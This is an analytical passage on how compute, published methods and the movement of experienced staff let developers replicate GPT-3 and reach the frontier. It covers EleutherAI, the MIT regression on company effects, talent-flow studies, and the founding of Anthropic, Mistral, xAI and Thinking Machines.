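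For GPT-3's operations on A100s, *Q* × *P* is about $0.8 million. Cottier assumed that a leading laboratory could achieve *K* = 2 and *U* = 0.5, and that owning its chips would lower *D* to 0.3, for a total of about $1 million. A small, less experienced team that rents its chips might have *K* = 5, *U* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.63, for a total of about $8.6 million. The leading laboratory's total is lower by a factof about four because it wastes fewer runs and uses its chips better, and by a further factor of about two because its chips cost less. Cottier chose these values by judgement, so the calculation doesn't prove that skill cuts the cost by a factor of four.

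### What sped others up

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up other developers' efforts to match it, followed by donated compute and then open-source training tools. The publicity came more from users than from the paper, which OpenAI had deliberately made dull. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed low for six weeks, then rose sharply in July 2020, when people with early access showed it writing working code.

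Donated compute let groups with little money train large models. French state agencies gave the BLOOM project computing time worth about $3.4 million. The most important open tool was Megatron-LM, Nvidia's code for splitting a model across many GPUs. The developers of OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all built on it.

All nine developers disclosed their architecture and training settings, which Cottier thought would save a replicator about 8 percent of its total compute. Few released their code. He guessed that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks, because Meta had more talent and resources. These estimates fit the idea that experienced teams depend less on what others publish, but they aren't evidence for it, because Cottier assumed it when making them.

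The largest saving in compute came from DeepMind's March 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. By DeepMind's formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens should do equally well with about a third of that compute. Anyone could use this result immediately without hiring new people, but Meta had already trained OPT-175B.

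### EleutherAI and the missing chips

EleutherAI is the closest example of what people could do with published knowledge and very little money. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Leahy had already tried to replicate GPT-2, its predecessor. EleutherAI's retrospective on its first year (2021) describes a group of hobbyists, students and engineers, many without the usual credentials.

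Google gave the group free use of its own AI chips, but there were so few that training a GPT-3-like model would have taken more than two years, VentureBeat reported. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave offered GPUs for a model of GPT-3's scale. While the volunteers waited for the GPUs, they used Google's chips to train GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. GPT-J came out just over a year after the GPT-3 paper and performed about as well as OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

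By July 2021 EleutherAI had code that it believed could train a 175-billion-parameter model, but a worldwide GPU shortage delayed CoreWeave's cluster until late in the year. Getting the cluster's network to work well took two weeks of trial and error. The volunteers had set aside too little storage for saved copies of the model, and the run crashed more than once because somebody forgot to move them. In January 2022 they finished the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B, using about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. The paper *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that the model gained much more from a few worked examples in its prompt than GPT-3 models of similar size did.

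The volunteers had planned to stop after one pass through their 300 billion tokens of text, but the model was still improving, so they went on to 400 billion. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper later showed that this was about the right amount for a model of that size.

Cottier thinks the group stopped at 20 billion parameters because it lacked GPUs. Black, who did the largest share of the work, told him that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. After reading a draft, Black put the chance that the group had enough talent at 40 to 50 percent. Cottier thought this was too high, because a larger run would have brought unforeseen problems, but he still put it above 20 percent.

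EleutherAI says it chose not to try again. It had trained large models so that researchers could study them, and by the end of 2022 other developers had released bigger ones, including one as large as GPT-3. The volunteers then turned to the research they had wanted to do all along. This explains why EleutherAI never trained a successor of GPT-3's size, but not why it fell short of that size originally, since its agreement with CoreWeave had been for a model that large. Neither this explanation nor the one for the original shortfall involves a lack of knowledge, though only an attempt at 175 billion parameters could have ruled that out.

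EleutherAI also learned from more than published papers. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, told Cottier that the team had talked a lot with researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had learned much from its own smaller models. Like Collins's successful laser builders, it had contact with people who had done the work before. Members soon took their own know-how to companies. Gao and Ben Wang, who had worked on GPT-J, went to OpenAI, others joined Stability AI, and Leahy founded a company called Conjecture. The group struggled to keep volunteers once it had taught them skills that companies paid so much for.

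### What nine cases can show

The finding that compute was the main obstacle follows partly from how the study defined a GPT-3-like model. Training had to use at least 10^23 operations, so a group with skill but few chips could not qualify. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B fall below this threshold, although they are some of the best evidence that know-how had spread. Cottier also had to rely on public information, which leaves out unpublished work such as Anthropic's early models.

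Cottier classed Gopher as incremental research, a label that does not account for Irving's move from OpenAI. He also warned that many of his figures could be wrong by a factor of ten and that he was generalising from a few cases in one narrow field. The order of events is much more certain than the costs or the ranking of causes. It shows that several well-funded companies built models of this kind within two years, mostly without hiring the people who had made GPT-3, as far as the case studies record.

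Cottier's main prediction about publication has held up. He was 70 percent confident that the three leading developers at the time, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method. He was also 65 percent confident that Google would release fewer of its best models, and Google has kept its strongest Gemini models closed while giving away smaller models.

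He also expected that, for at least five years, some developer would stay within a year of the frontier and deliberately release its models, as Meta had done. That period runs to late 2027, but this prediction has also been right so far, since the best open models have usually been months behind.

Cottier also predicted, less accurately, that the leading developers would stay more than two years ahead of everyone else in the ability to build the strongest models. That may still be true of their lead over universities and volunteer groups, but several companies founded in 2023 came within six months of the frontier before the end of 2024.

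## Statistics on compute, company skill and movement of staff

Cottier named compute as the main obstacle, but nine cases cannot show how much a developer's skill adds once it has the chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to measure this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* using 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They asked whether leading developers have their own methods for getting more out of the same compute, or mostly just buy more of it.

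### How the regression works

The measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, with scores rescaled so that random guessing earns zero. A gain of ten points is harder near the top of the scale than in the middle, so Mertens and colleagues converted each score *y* into log-odds, ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)). They then fitted this equation:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* × log₁₀(*c*) + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

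Here *c* is the compute used in training, and *β* is the gain in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. The term *δ* depends on which of three periods the model came out in, and represents progress that all developers share. The term *ν* is the same for all of a company's models and represents its lasting advantage, the "secret sauce". The term *ε* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained about a particular model. Ten companies have their own *ν*. The rest form three groups by the typical size of their models, and the group with the smallest models is the baseline for the ten companies and the other two groups.

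The estimate of *β* is 0.79. A model that scores 40 percent has log-odds of ln(0.4 / 0.6), or −0.41. Ten times the compute raises that to 0.38, which is a score of about 60 percent.

Dividing any other effect by *β* gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. DeepSeek's company effect is 0.28, equivalent to 10^(0.28 / 0.79), or 2.3 times the compute, and it raises a score of 40 percent to about 47 percent. The shared progress, measured as the effect of the last period relative to the first, is 0.69. This is equivalent to 7.5 times the compute and would raise the same 40 percent score to 57 percent.

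### How much of the difference compute explains

Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much of the variation in scores is explained by compute, period and company. The method adds these three factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation and company effects explain 14 percent. Among the 122 models from the ten main developers, compute's share rises to 45 percent. Company effects reach 34 percent in one of the smaller samples. Period effects, which capture shared progress, explain between 3 and 10 percent.

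Between 32 and 47 percent of the variation remains unexplained, depending on the sample. Within the ten main companies, a model at the 90th percentile of this unexplained variation uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. With equal compute, the weaker model might score 40 percent and the stronger one 70. Differences in post-training probably explain some of this gap. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the main source of scores, 770 of the models derive from only 211 base models, and the researchers gave each derived model the compute of its base. The 809 models therefore represent far fewer pretraining runs. Still, a company's skill evidently varies across the models it trains.

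The study's best-known result, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, comes from only two models, the top scorers of the first and last periods. Compute accounts for 77 percent of performance for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between the two, the score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3. The unexplained remainder subtracted 1.3, because Llama 2 70B scored higher than the regression predicted and GPT-4.5 scored lower.

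These figures depend on how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5, which it has not published. For closed models the researchers relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 operations, about 4 × 10^27. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.4 × 10^25, some 60 times lower, but it is derived from the model's benchmark scores, so it is not an independent check. A better check is Epoch AI's separate estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 chips running for 165 days at their full 16-bit speed would have done only about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, about a third of the study's figure.

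At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, the hardware estimates give between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations. With the study's own *β*, compute then accounts for between two thirds and nearly nine tenths of the rise since Llama 2. But *β* is also smaller for large models. In the half of the main developers' models trained with the most compute, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, which lowers the share to between 40 and 52 percent. Compute probably still contributed more than anything else, but the figure of "80 to 90 percent" is much too precise.

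Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. Compute then explains 1.5 of the roughly 1.8 rise in log-odds, which appears to confirm the main result. However, their compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 operations, matches a count of all 671 billion parameters, and this mixture-of-experts model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, 18 times less. This is close to the 4 × 10^24 that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. With the lower figure, extra compute explains only about a quarter of the rise from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3. The rest would have to come from better methods, whether shared or DeepSeek's own.

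### What a company effect contains

The table lists the company effects for all 809 models, with standard errors in brackets. An effect less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. The last column compares each company with Nvidia, using a separate regression on the 61 largest models of the ten main developers.

| Company | Effect on log-odds, all models | Equivalent compute factor | Effect among large models, compared with Nvidia |
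|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60 | 2.49 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 | 2.32 |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 | 2.83 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 | 2.73 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 | 2.61 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 | 2.08 |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 | 2.45 |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 | 2.03 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 | 2.43 |

Microsoft's sixfold lead over OpenAI in the company effect is more likely due to the kind of model it released than to skill alone. Its best-known models of the period were the small Phi models, which its researchers trained on heavily filtered web pages and on textbook-like text written by larger models. That text probably suits an exam like MMLU-Pro particularly well, and Microsoft's total excludes the compute of the models that wrote it.

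Nvidia benefits in the same way. Its Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a main developer to reach 15 percent on the exam, supposedly needed only 10^21.4 operations, 50 times less than Google's Flan-UL2 in early 2023. But Nvidia made it by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining the remainder on that model's outputs, and the figure covers only the retraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a small model's compute should include that of a larger model that produced its training data. Including it would greatly reduce the apparent advantage of companies that specialise in small models.

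Among large models, Microsoft's advantage over the other leading developers disappears, and Nvidia drops from first place to last. Mertens and colleagues say the company effect may include data, teacher models and engineering as well as methods, and the regression cannot separate their contributions.

DeepSeek's last place in the full sample deserves little weight. The company's effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the error in counting V3's parameters makes it look less efficient than it was. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are even less certain, because the data include few of their models and the compute figures for those are mostly guesses by outsiders.

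With that caution, the last column suggests that two new developers, xAI and Anthropic, used compute about as well as established companies by the time their large models entered the data. They rank first and third for efficiency among large models, while Meta, which has long experience in AI research, ranks ahead of only Nvidia. At equal compute, an xAI model would score about 60 percent where a Meta model scored 40 percent. The data do not show how the new developers reached that point, because the regression gives each company a single effect for the whole period.

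### Why compute and know-how are hard to separate

The regression controls for each company's average skill, but skill that grows while a company is also buying more chips is counted as an effect of compute. This is probably common, since the early models that help a company raise money for chips also give its staff experience. Developers also test a method on a scaling ladder before spending heavily on it, so the largest runs tend to use the best methods. Both make the estimated effect of compute too large. Random errors in the compute data have the opposite effect, because they make the coefficient too small. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

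Some know-how also helps more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times less to reach a better one. A regression in which skill multiplies compute by a constant cannot represent a benefit that grows with scale, so part of that benefit is counted as an effect of compute. A developer with few chips would also gain less from learning such a method.

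The data also stop in March 2025, and the researchers left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they could not count the compute those models use while answering. With those models added, compute mattered somewhat less to the frontier but remained the largest factor. Later in 2025, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, very probably with less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training techniques, which by its rough estimate let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining.

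GPT-5's success therefore seems to come from know-how, but OpenAI spent heavily to acquire it. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The MIT figures count only the final training run, so they leave out the cost of know-how gained through experiments. This is a large omission because, according to Epoch AI, most of the compute that developers buy goes to experiments.

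### Do companies gain from hiring people who know more?

If know-how travels with people, companies that hire from knowledge-rich employers should do better afterwards. Economists call this learning by hiring, and have tested it on large collections of online career profiles. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to track AI workers who joined American public companies. For each hiring company, they calculated the share of staff at each previous employer who were AI workers, then averaged these shares, giving more weight to employers that had supplied more of the hires. They tested whether companies with higher averages had higher sales, after accounting for their materials, capital and staff.

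Hiring from companies with a larger share of AI workers went with slightly higher productivity. The effect was about 0.5 percent, with both quantities measured as logarithms, so doubling the AI share at the hires' previous employers went with about 0.35 percent more sales from the same inputs. Studies of ordinary IT workers find effects of 2 to 3 percent. Wang and colleagues still consider the AI effect larger relative to its scale, because AI workers were only about 0.2 percent of the workforce, compared with 2 percent for IT workers.

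The effect of the AI share also stopped being statistically significant once Wang and colleagues accounted for how the previous employer was organised. Hires from "flat" companies, with few layers of management, seemed to bring the benefit. But they measured flatness by dividing a company's employees by its number of levels, and they recognised at most twelve levels. A company with 60,000 employees and twelve levels therefore scores 5,000, while one with 60 employees and six levels scores 10. The result may mean only that hiring from big companies helps, which would be little evidence that a start-up's working habits are valuable.

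In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified about 2,000 of the most cited AI scientists and followed some 22,000 of their graduate students and postdocs into jobs in the United States. Companies that hired these trainees became 8 to 13 percent more productive, and the gain grew over time. An earlier study that they cite found no significant effect on productivity from hiring AI workers in general. Together, the findings suggest that a few people with rare knowledge matter more than the number of AI staff. Because the trainees came from universities, the study is evidence that skill moves with people, but not that it moves between rival companies.

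*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranks listed companies by their place in the network of AI workers' job moves. It uses about 535 million records to build yearly networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The ranking uses PageRank, the method Google devised for web pages, so a company scores highly if it attracts AI workers from companies that themselves attract many. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its value was about 2.3 percent higher the next year, after controlling for its assets and the size of its workforce. In the same regression, having more AI employees was not associated with a higher value.

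Li and colleagues also studied companies that suddenly became much more central, matching each with a similar company that had not. The two companies' values had moved together before the jump, but afterwards the company that had jumped was worth about 10 percent more. Its revenue also grew, but the evidence for higher earnings was weak. Matching makes this stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but a company with a promising new strategy may attract investors and skilled workers at the same time. They acknowledge this, and also note that a high rank may reflect a good reputation as an employer, without any transfer of knowledge.

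Wang and colleagues tried to isolate the cause by using differences in how strictly American states enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. These differences affect whom a company can hire but should not otherwise affect its sales. The researchers still found a positive effect, but it was larger than in the simple regression, and they interpreted only its direction. They compared companies within an industry rather than each company with its own past, so the result may simply reflect that well-run companies are better at recruiting from good employers.

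None of these studies measures how well a company trains models. They measure sales, productivity and market value, and they cover only publicly listed companies, which excluded Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek in those years. Two of the studies also identify AI workers by keywords in job titles and descriptions, so an engineer who maintains a bank's chatbot counts the same as one who has pretrained a large model. An effect of 0.5 percent for the average AI worker is therefore compatible with a very large effect for a few.

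### The flows between leading AI companies

In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company, on moves among AI developers. The figures cover 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to 2 in the summer of 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the latest 12 months, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

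Anthropic's record fits the idea that hiring comes before success. In November 2025, when it was hiring 22 people for each one who left, its best model was 7.3 months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. By June 2026 it had the top score. But Anthropic's technical staff more than doubled every year, and a company growing that fast will have a high ratio of hires to departures whatever its hires know. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues had left partly for shares in companies about to go public, and partly out of frustration with Google's position in the race. Staff were therefore joining companies that were already succeeding, as well as helping them succeed.

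Total staff numbers can also be misleading. At DeepMind, people who specialised in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2 percent of leavers and 15.6 percent of new arrivals, so the company was losing ground in the field where it competes with Anthropic, even though its total staff was growing. A proper test would need data on who had trained large models before, when they moved, and how efficiently their new employer trained models before and after they joined. A company that changes its team but keeps most of its chips, as Meta did in 2025, comes closer to such a test than any of the statistics.

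### Can a developer with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Chinese developers have tried to keep up with much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways to close such a gap: inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Each closes the gap only to the extent that it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

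Having few chips probably does not make a company more inventive overall. It forces the company to use compute economically, and may make it more willing to try risky ideas, since a failed run costs less. DeepSeek has produced several influential methods. But richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Companies with a great deal of compute also developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, although some of these may not have needed that much.

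Reproducing the leaders' methods can be quick. Seven months after DeepMind showed the results of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had a similar system, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. It scored 80 on a standard measure, against 90 for AlphaFold 2. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI relays a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique in about two weeks. But followers still have to find out which details matter and then complete a training run of perhaps three months, while the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, so they evidently still need their own trial and error despite what they learn from others. The leaders can also copy followers, especially from open models, and researchers move in both directions.

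Epoch AI thinks only the third method, distillation, clearly favours the poorer company. It guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it.

A rough calculation can test this guess against the measured lags. The compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. The MIT estimate of shared progress, 7.5-fold between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, is equivalent to about 3.5-fold a year. Together, these raise the frontier's effective compute about 17-fold a year, or tenfold in just under ten months. A developer with the same methods as the leaders and a tenth of their compute should therefore be about ten months behind. On public benchmarks the best open models, most of them Chinese, have usually been four or five months behind, which corresponds to a threefold gap in effective compute. Their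 developers would then have made up about a threefold difference in other ways, much as Epoch AI guessed. On private benchmarks the models were 8 to 10 months behind, which would mean their developers had made up almost nothing.

The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. Epoch AI warns that some estimates of progress in methods could change almost tenfold under different statistical assumptions. The tenfold gap also refers to a company's whole spending on compute, while the growth rate refers to single training runs. The largest runs have not produced the best models, and most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. At that slower rate, a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of at least 16 months, so even a developer 8 to 10 months behind must have found a substitute for the chips it lacked.

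## Companies founded by people who had already trained large models

People who had already built large models elsewhere founded Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and Thinking Machines, and each company had its own model within a year and a half. These cases help show how much a few experienced people contribute, which career statistics cannot.

| Company | Founded | What the founders had worked on | First model of its own | Months |
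|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | early 2021 | GPT-3 | a series of up to 52 billion parameters, December 2021 | about 11 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | DeepMind's Chinchilla, Meta's LLaMA | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 5 |
| xAI | March 2023 | research at DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Grok-1, 314 billion parameters, November 2023 | 8 |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | ChatGPT and GPT-4o | Inkling, 975 billion parameters, July 2026 | 17 |

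The last column gives the months to the first model that the company described or released, regardless of quality, so reaching a competitive model took longer. Anthropic described its first models but never released them. Mistral 7B is small enough to run on one graphics card. Mistral's first larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture of experts with 47 billion parameters, came out about eight months after the company was founded.

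### The small network the founders came from

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps the links between about 60 leading figures and 40 organisations. OpenAI is at the centre, because more people have moved into and out of it than any other organisation on the map. OpenAI had recruited heavily from Google Brain, Google's research group for neural networks. The table lists some of the careers on the map, with the year each person arrived if Fletcher and Khan give it.

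| Person | Path |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain (2015), OpenAI (2016), Anthropic (2021) |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain (2015), OpenAI, Anthropic (2021) |
| John Schulman | OpenAI (co-founder), Anthropic (2024), Thinking Machines (2025) |
| Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz | Google Brain, OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI (2026) |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind (2017), OpenAI (2020), DeepMind (2022), xAI (2023) |
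| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI (2021), xAI (2023), OpenAI (2024) |
| Arthur Mensch | DeepMind, Mistral (2023) |
| Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | Meta, Mistral (2023) |
| Noam Shazeer | Google, Character.AI (2021), Google DeepMind (2024) |

Anthropic's founders had spent two to four years at OpenAI, and Thinking Machines' founders had spent an average of three to four years there. A laboratory's methods can therefore reach a rival within a few years even if the laboratory publishes nothing. People also return to their former laboratories, presumably bringing knowledge from the new ones.

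The map is weaker evidence that know-how moved than it looks. Its links include investments and research collaborations as well as jobs, and Fletcher and Khan chose people for their leading roles, so any company with a famous founder will seem well connected. They also trace nearly every important model back to OpenAI, which fits Anthropic and Thinking Machines. But Mistral's founders, as they acknowledge, came from the European offices of DeepMind and Meta, and most of DeepSeek's staff did not come from leading laboratories.

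### Anthropic

Fletcher and Khan name eight senior people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and say they left over OpenAI's approach to safety. Six of the eight co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which has 31 authors. The six include Tom Brown, the paper's lead author, and Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had also worked out scaling laws, formulas that predict how far the loss will fall as a developer adds parameters, text and compute. So the group knew how to train the strongest language model of the time and could estimate how good a bigger one would be before paying to train it.

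Anthropic's founders had to replace OpenAI's code, data and computers. Anthropic's paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, from December 2021, describes a series of models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. The team trained them on 400 billion tokens of web pages, books and code, and took some of the smaller parts of that text from the Pile, a public data set that EleutherAI had assembled. At six operations per parameter per token, training the largest model took about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, 40 percent as many as GPT-3.

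Eleven months after leaving, the people who had made GPT-3 described a model smaller than GPT-3. The paper was about making models helpful and honest, which did not require a record size, and Anthropic may have had larger models that it had not disclosed. Lack of money was probably not the reason, since the company had raised $124 million in May 2021, about two and a half times Cottier's estimate of the cost of all the compute that went into GPT-3.

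Anthropic turned next to post-training. In April 2022 it published a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the better of two answers and the model learns to give answers like the ones they prefer. Brown and Amodei had both worked on the 2017 paper that showed the method working on video games and simulated robots. Anthropic applied it to models across its full range of sizes. The small models got worse at standard tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better at questions posed without worked examples, so a team that had tried the method only on small models would have concluded that it did harm.

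According to its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, about 15 months after its founding, and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4, so counting to the release date makes Anthropic look about a year slower than it was. Anthropic did not publish Claude's size.

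By then it had raised another $580 million. It reached the top of Epoch AI's index in June 2026. That August, its Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 held the top two places on Artificial Analysis's index, with scores of 63 and 62 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Mistral

Mistral's founders came closest to repeating work they had just done. Lample and Lacroix were two of LLaMA's 14 authors, and Mensch had co-authored DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. Meta published the LLaMA models in February 2023, and the smallest had 7 billion parameters. Seven months later, Mistral released a better model with 7 billion parameters.

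Mistral said in its announcement that Mistral 7B took three months of intense work, in which the company assembled its team, rebuilt its training software and designed a data-processing system from scratch. The accompanying paper has 18 authors, including two more members of the LLaMA team, Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril, and three people who had worked on the open model BLOOM. Mistral had raised €105 million in June 2023, when it was a few weeks old. It trained the model partly on GPUs rented from CoreWeave and partly on Leonardo, a European public supercomputer.

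In Mistral's own tests, the model beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was nearly twice its size. Mistral did not disclose the training data, so outsiders could copy the model and read about its architecture but could not repeat its training. Much of the founders' advantage probably lay in choosing and cleaning text, since the architecture used ideas that other researchers had already published.

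Mistral's Mixtral matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in December 2023, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, came close to the frontier in July 2024. Mistral never got that close again, and by August 2026 it was almost 20 months behind the frontier according to Epoch's data, which may not cover all its models. It released Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, in December 2025, and the weights of Large 4, with a trillion parameters, in late October 2026.

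Mistral had far less compute than some competitors, but that may not fully explain why it fell behind. It trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, when xAI had been running a cluster of about 200,000 similar chips for most of a year. But DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 somewhat weaker chips, and that model was 3.4 months behind the frontier when it came out. Mistral also put much of its effort into small models and products for European companies, which do little to raise its score on a general index. The same founders were still running the company in 2025, so it had kept the know-how behind its quick start, but that was not enough to keep it near the frontier.

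### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven others. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) lists their backgrounds. Jimmy Ba had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, the rule that most developers came to use for adjusting a model's parameters. Babuschkin had worked at DeepMind and Christian Szegedy at Google, and others came from Microsoft and OpenAI. Fletcher and Khan think this group, unlike Anthropic's founders, did not share a research programme, and they see no sign in the Grok models of the scaling-law or post-training work that distinguished xAI's rivals.

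Despite the lack of a common programme, xAI started quickly. After its public launch in July 2023, it trained a prototype with 33 billion parameters, then Grok-1, which it announced that November. Grok-1 is a mixture of experts that uses a quarter of its 314 billion parameters for each token. On the tests xAI reported, it beat GPT-3.5 and trailed Claude 2 and GPT-4. The team had written its own training software using Rust, a programming language, and JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. This was partly to cope with hardware faults, which the announcement says include loose connections, degraded memory and chips that occasionally flip a bit at random.

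xAI then added chips faster than anyone. The sizes of Grok 3 and Grok 4 in the table follow from 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese press report which says that the six trillion parameters Musk announced for Grok 5 were double the size of their common base.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 314 billion | no published figure |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | no published figure | about 20,000 H100s, according to Musk |
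| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 3 trillion | the Colossus cluster, 100,000 growing to 200,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 3 trillion | Colossus, about 200,000 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 1.5 trillion | no published figure |
| Grok 5 | unreleased on 7 December 2026 | 6 or 10 trillion planned | Colossus II |

Grok 3 made other developers take notice. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, written the day after the model's release, called it a leading-edge model about 19 months after xAI's incorporation. That figure counts from xAI's public launch; from its incorporation in March 2023, it took 23 months. The article quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that reaching this level so quickly was unprecedented. However, he put the start at only about a year earlier, when Grok-1 was already in use.

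Interconnects thought the simplest explanation was scale, since xAI had set out to get the biggest cluster running as soon as possible. It judged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still trained models more efficiently, and noted that xAI had published only four evaluations of language ability, while rivals published 10 to 20. Mertens and colleagues instead ranked xAI first for efficiency among large models, but their compute figures are mostly guesses. However efficiently xAI trained them, Grok 3 and, that summer, Grok 4 were strong models.

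### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 with other former OpenAI employees (Fortune, 2026). Of the four founding teams, this one had the most recent experience with a frontier model. Zoph and Metz had led the post-training of GPT-4o, Schoenholz had led its optimisation, and Lilian Weng had been a vice president for research and safety. Schulman, the chief scientist, was a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had a product (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

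It was nevertheless the slowest of the four to produce a model. It first built Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt open models to their own uses, so its staff practised post-training on other developers' models before they had their own. According to Schulman, as reported by Latent Space (2026), pretraining of Inkling began in the winter of 2025–26, and from mid-January a small team built the training for coding, reasoning and tool use. The company released Inkling on 15 July. Making the model took about seven of the 17 months, and most of the rest passed before pretraining began.

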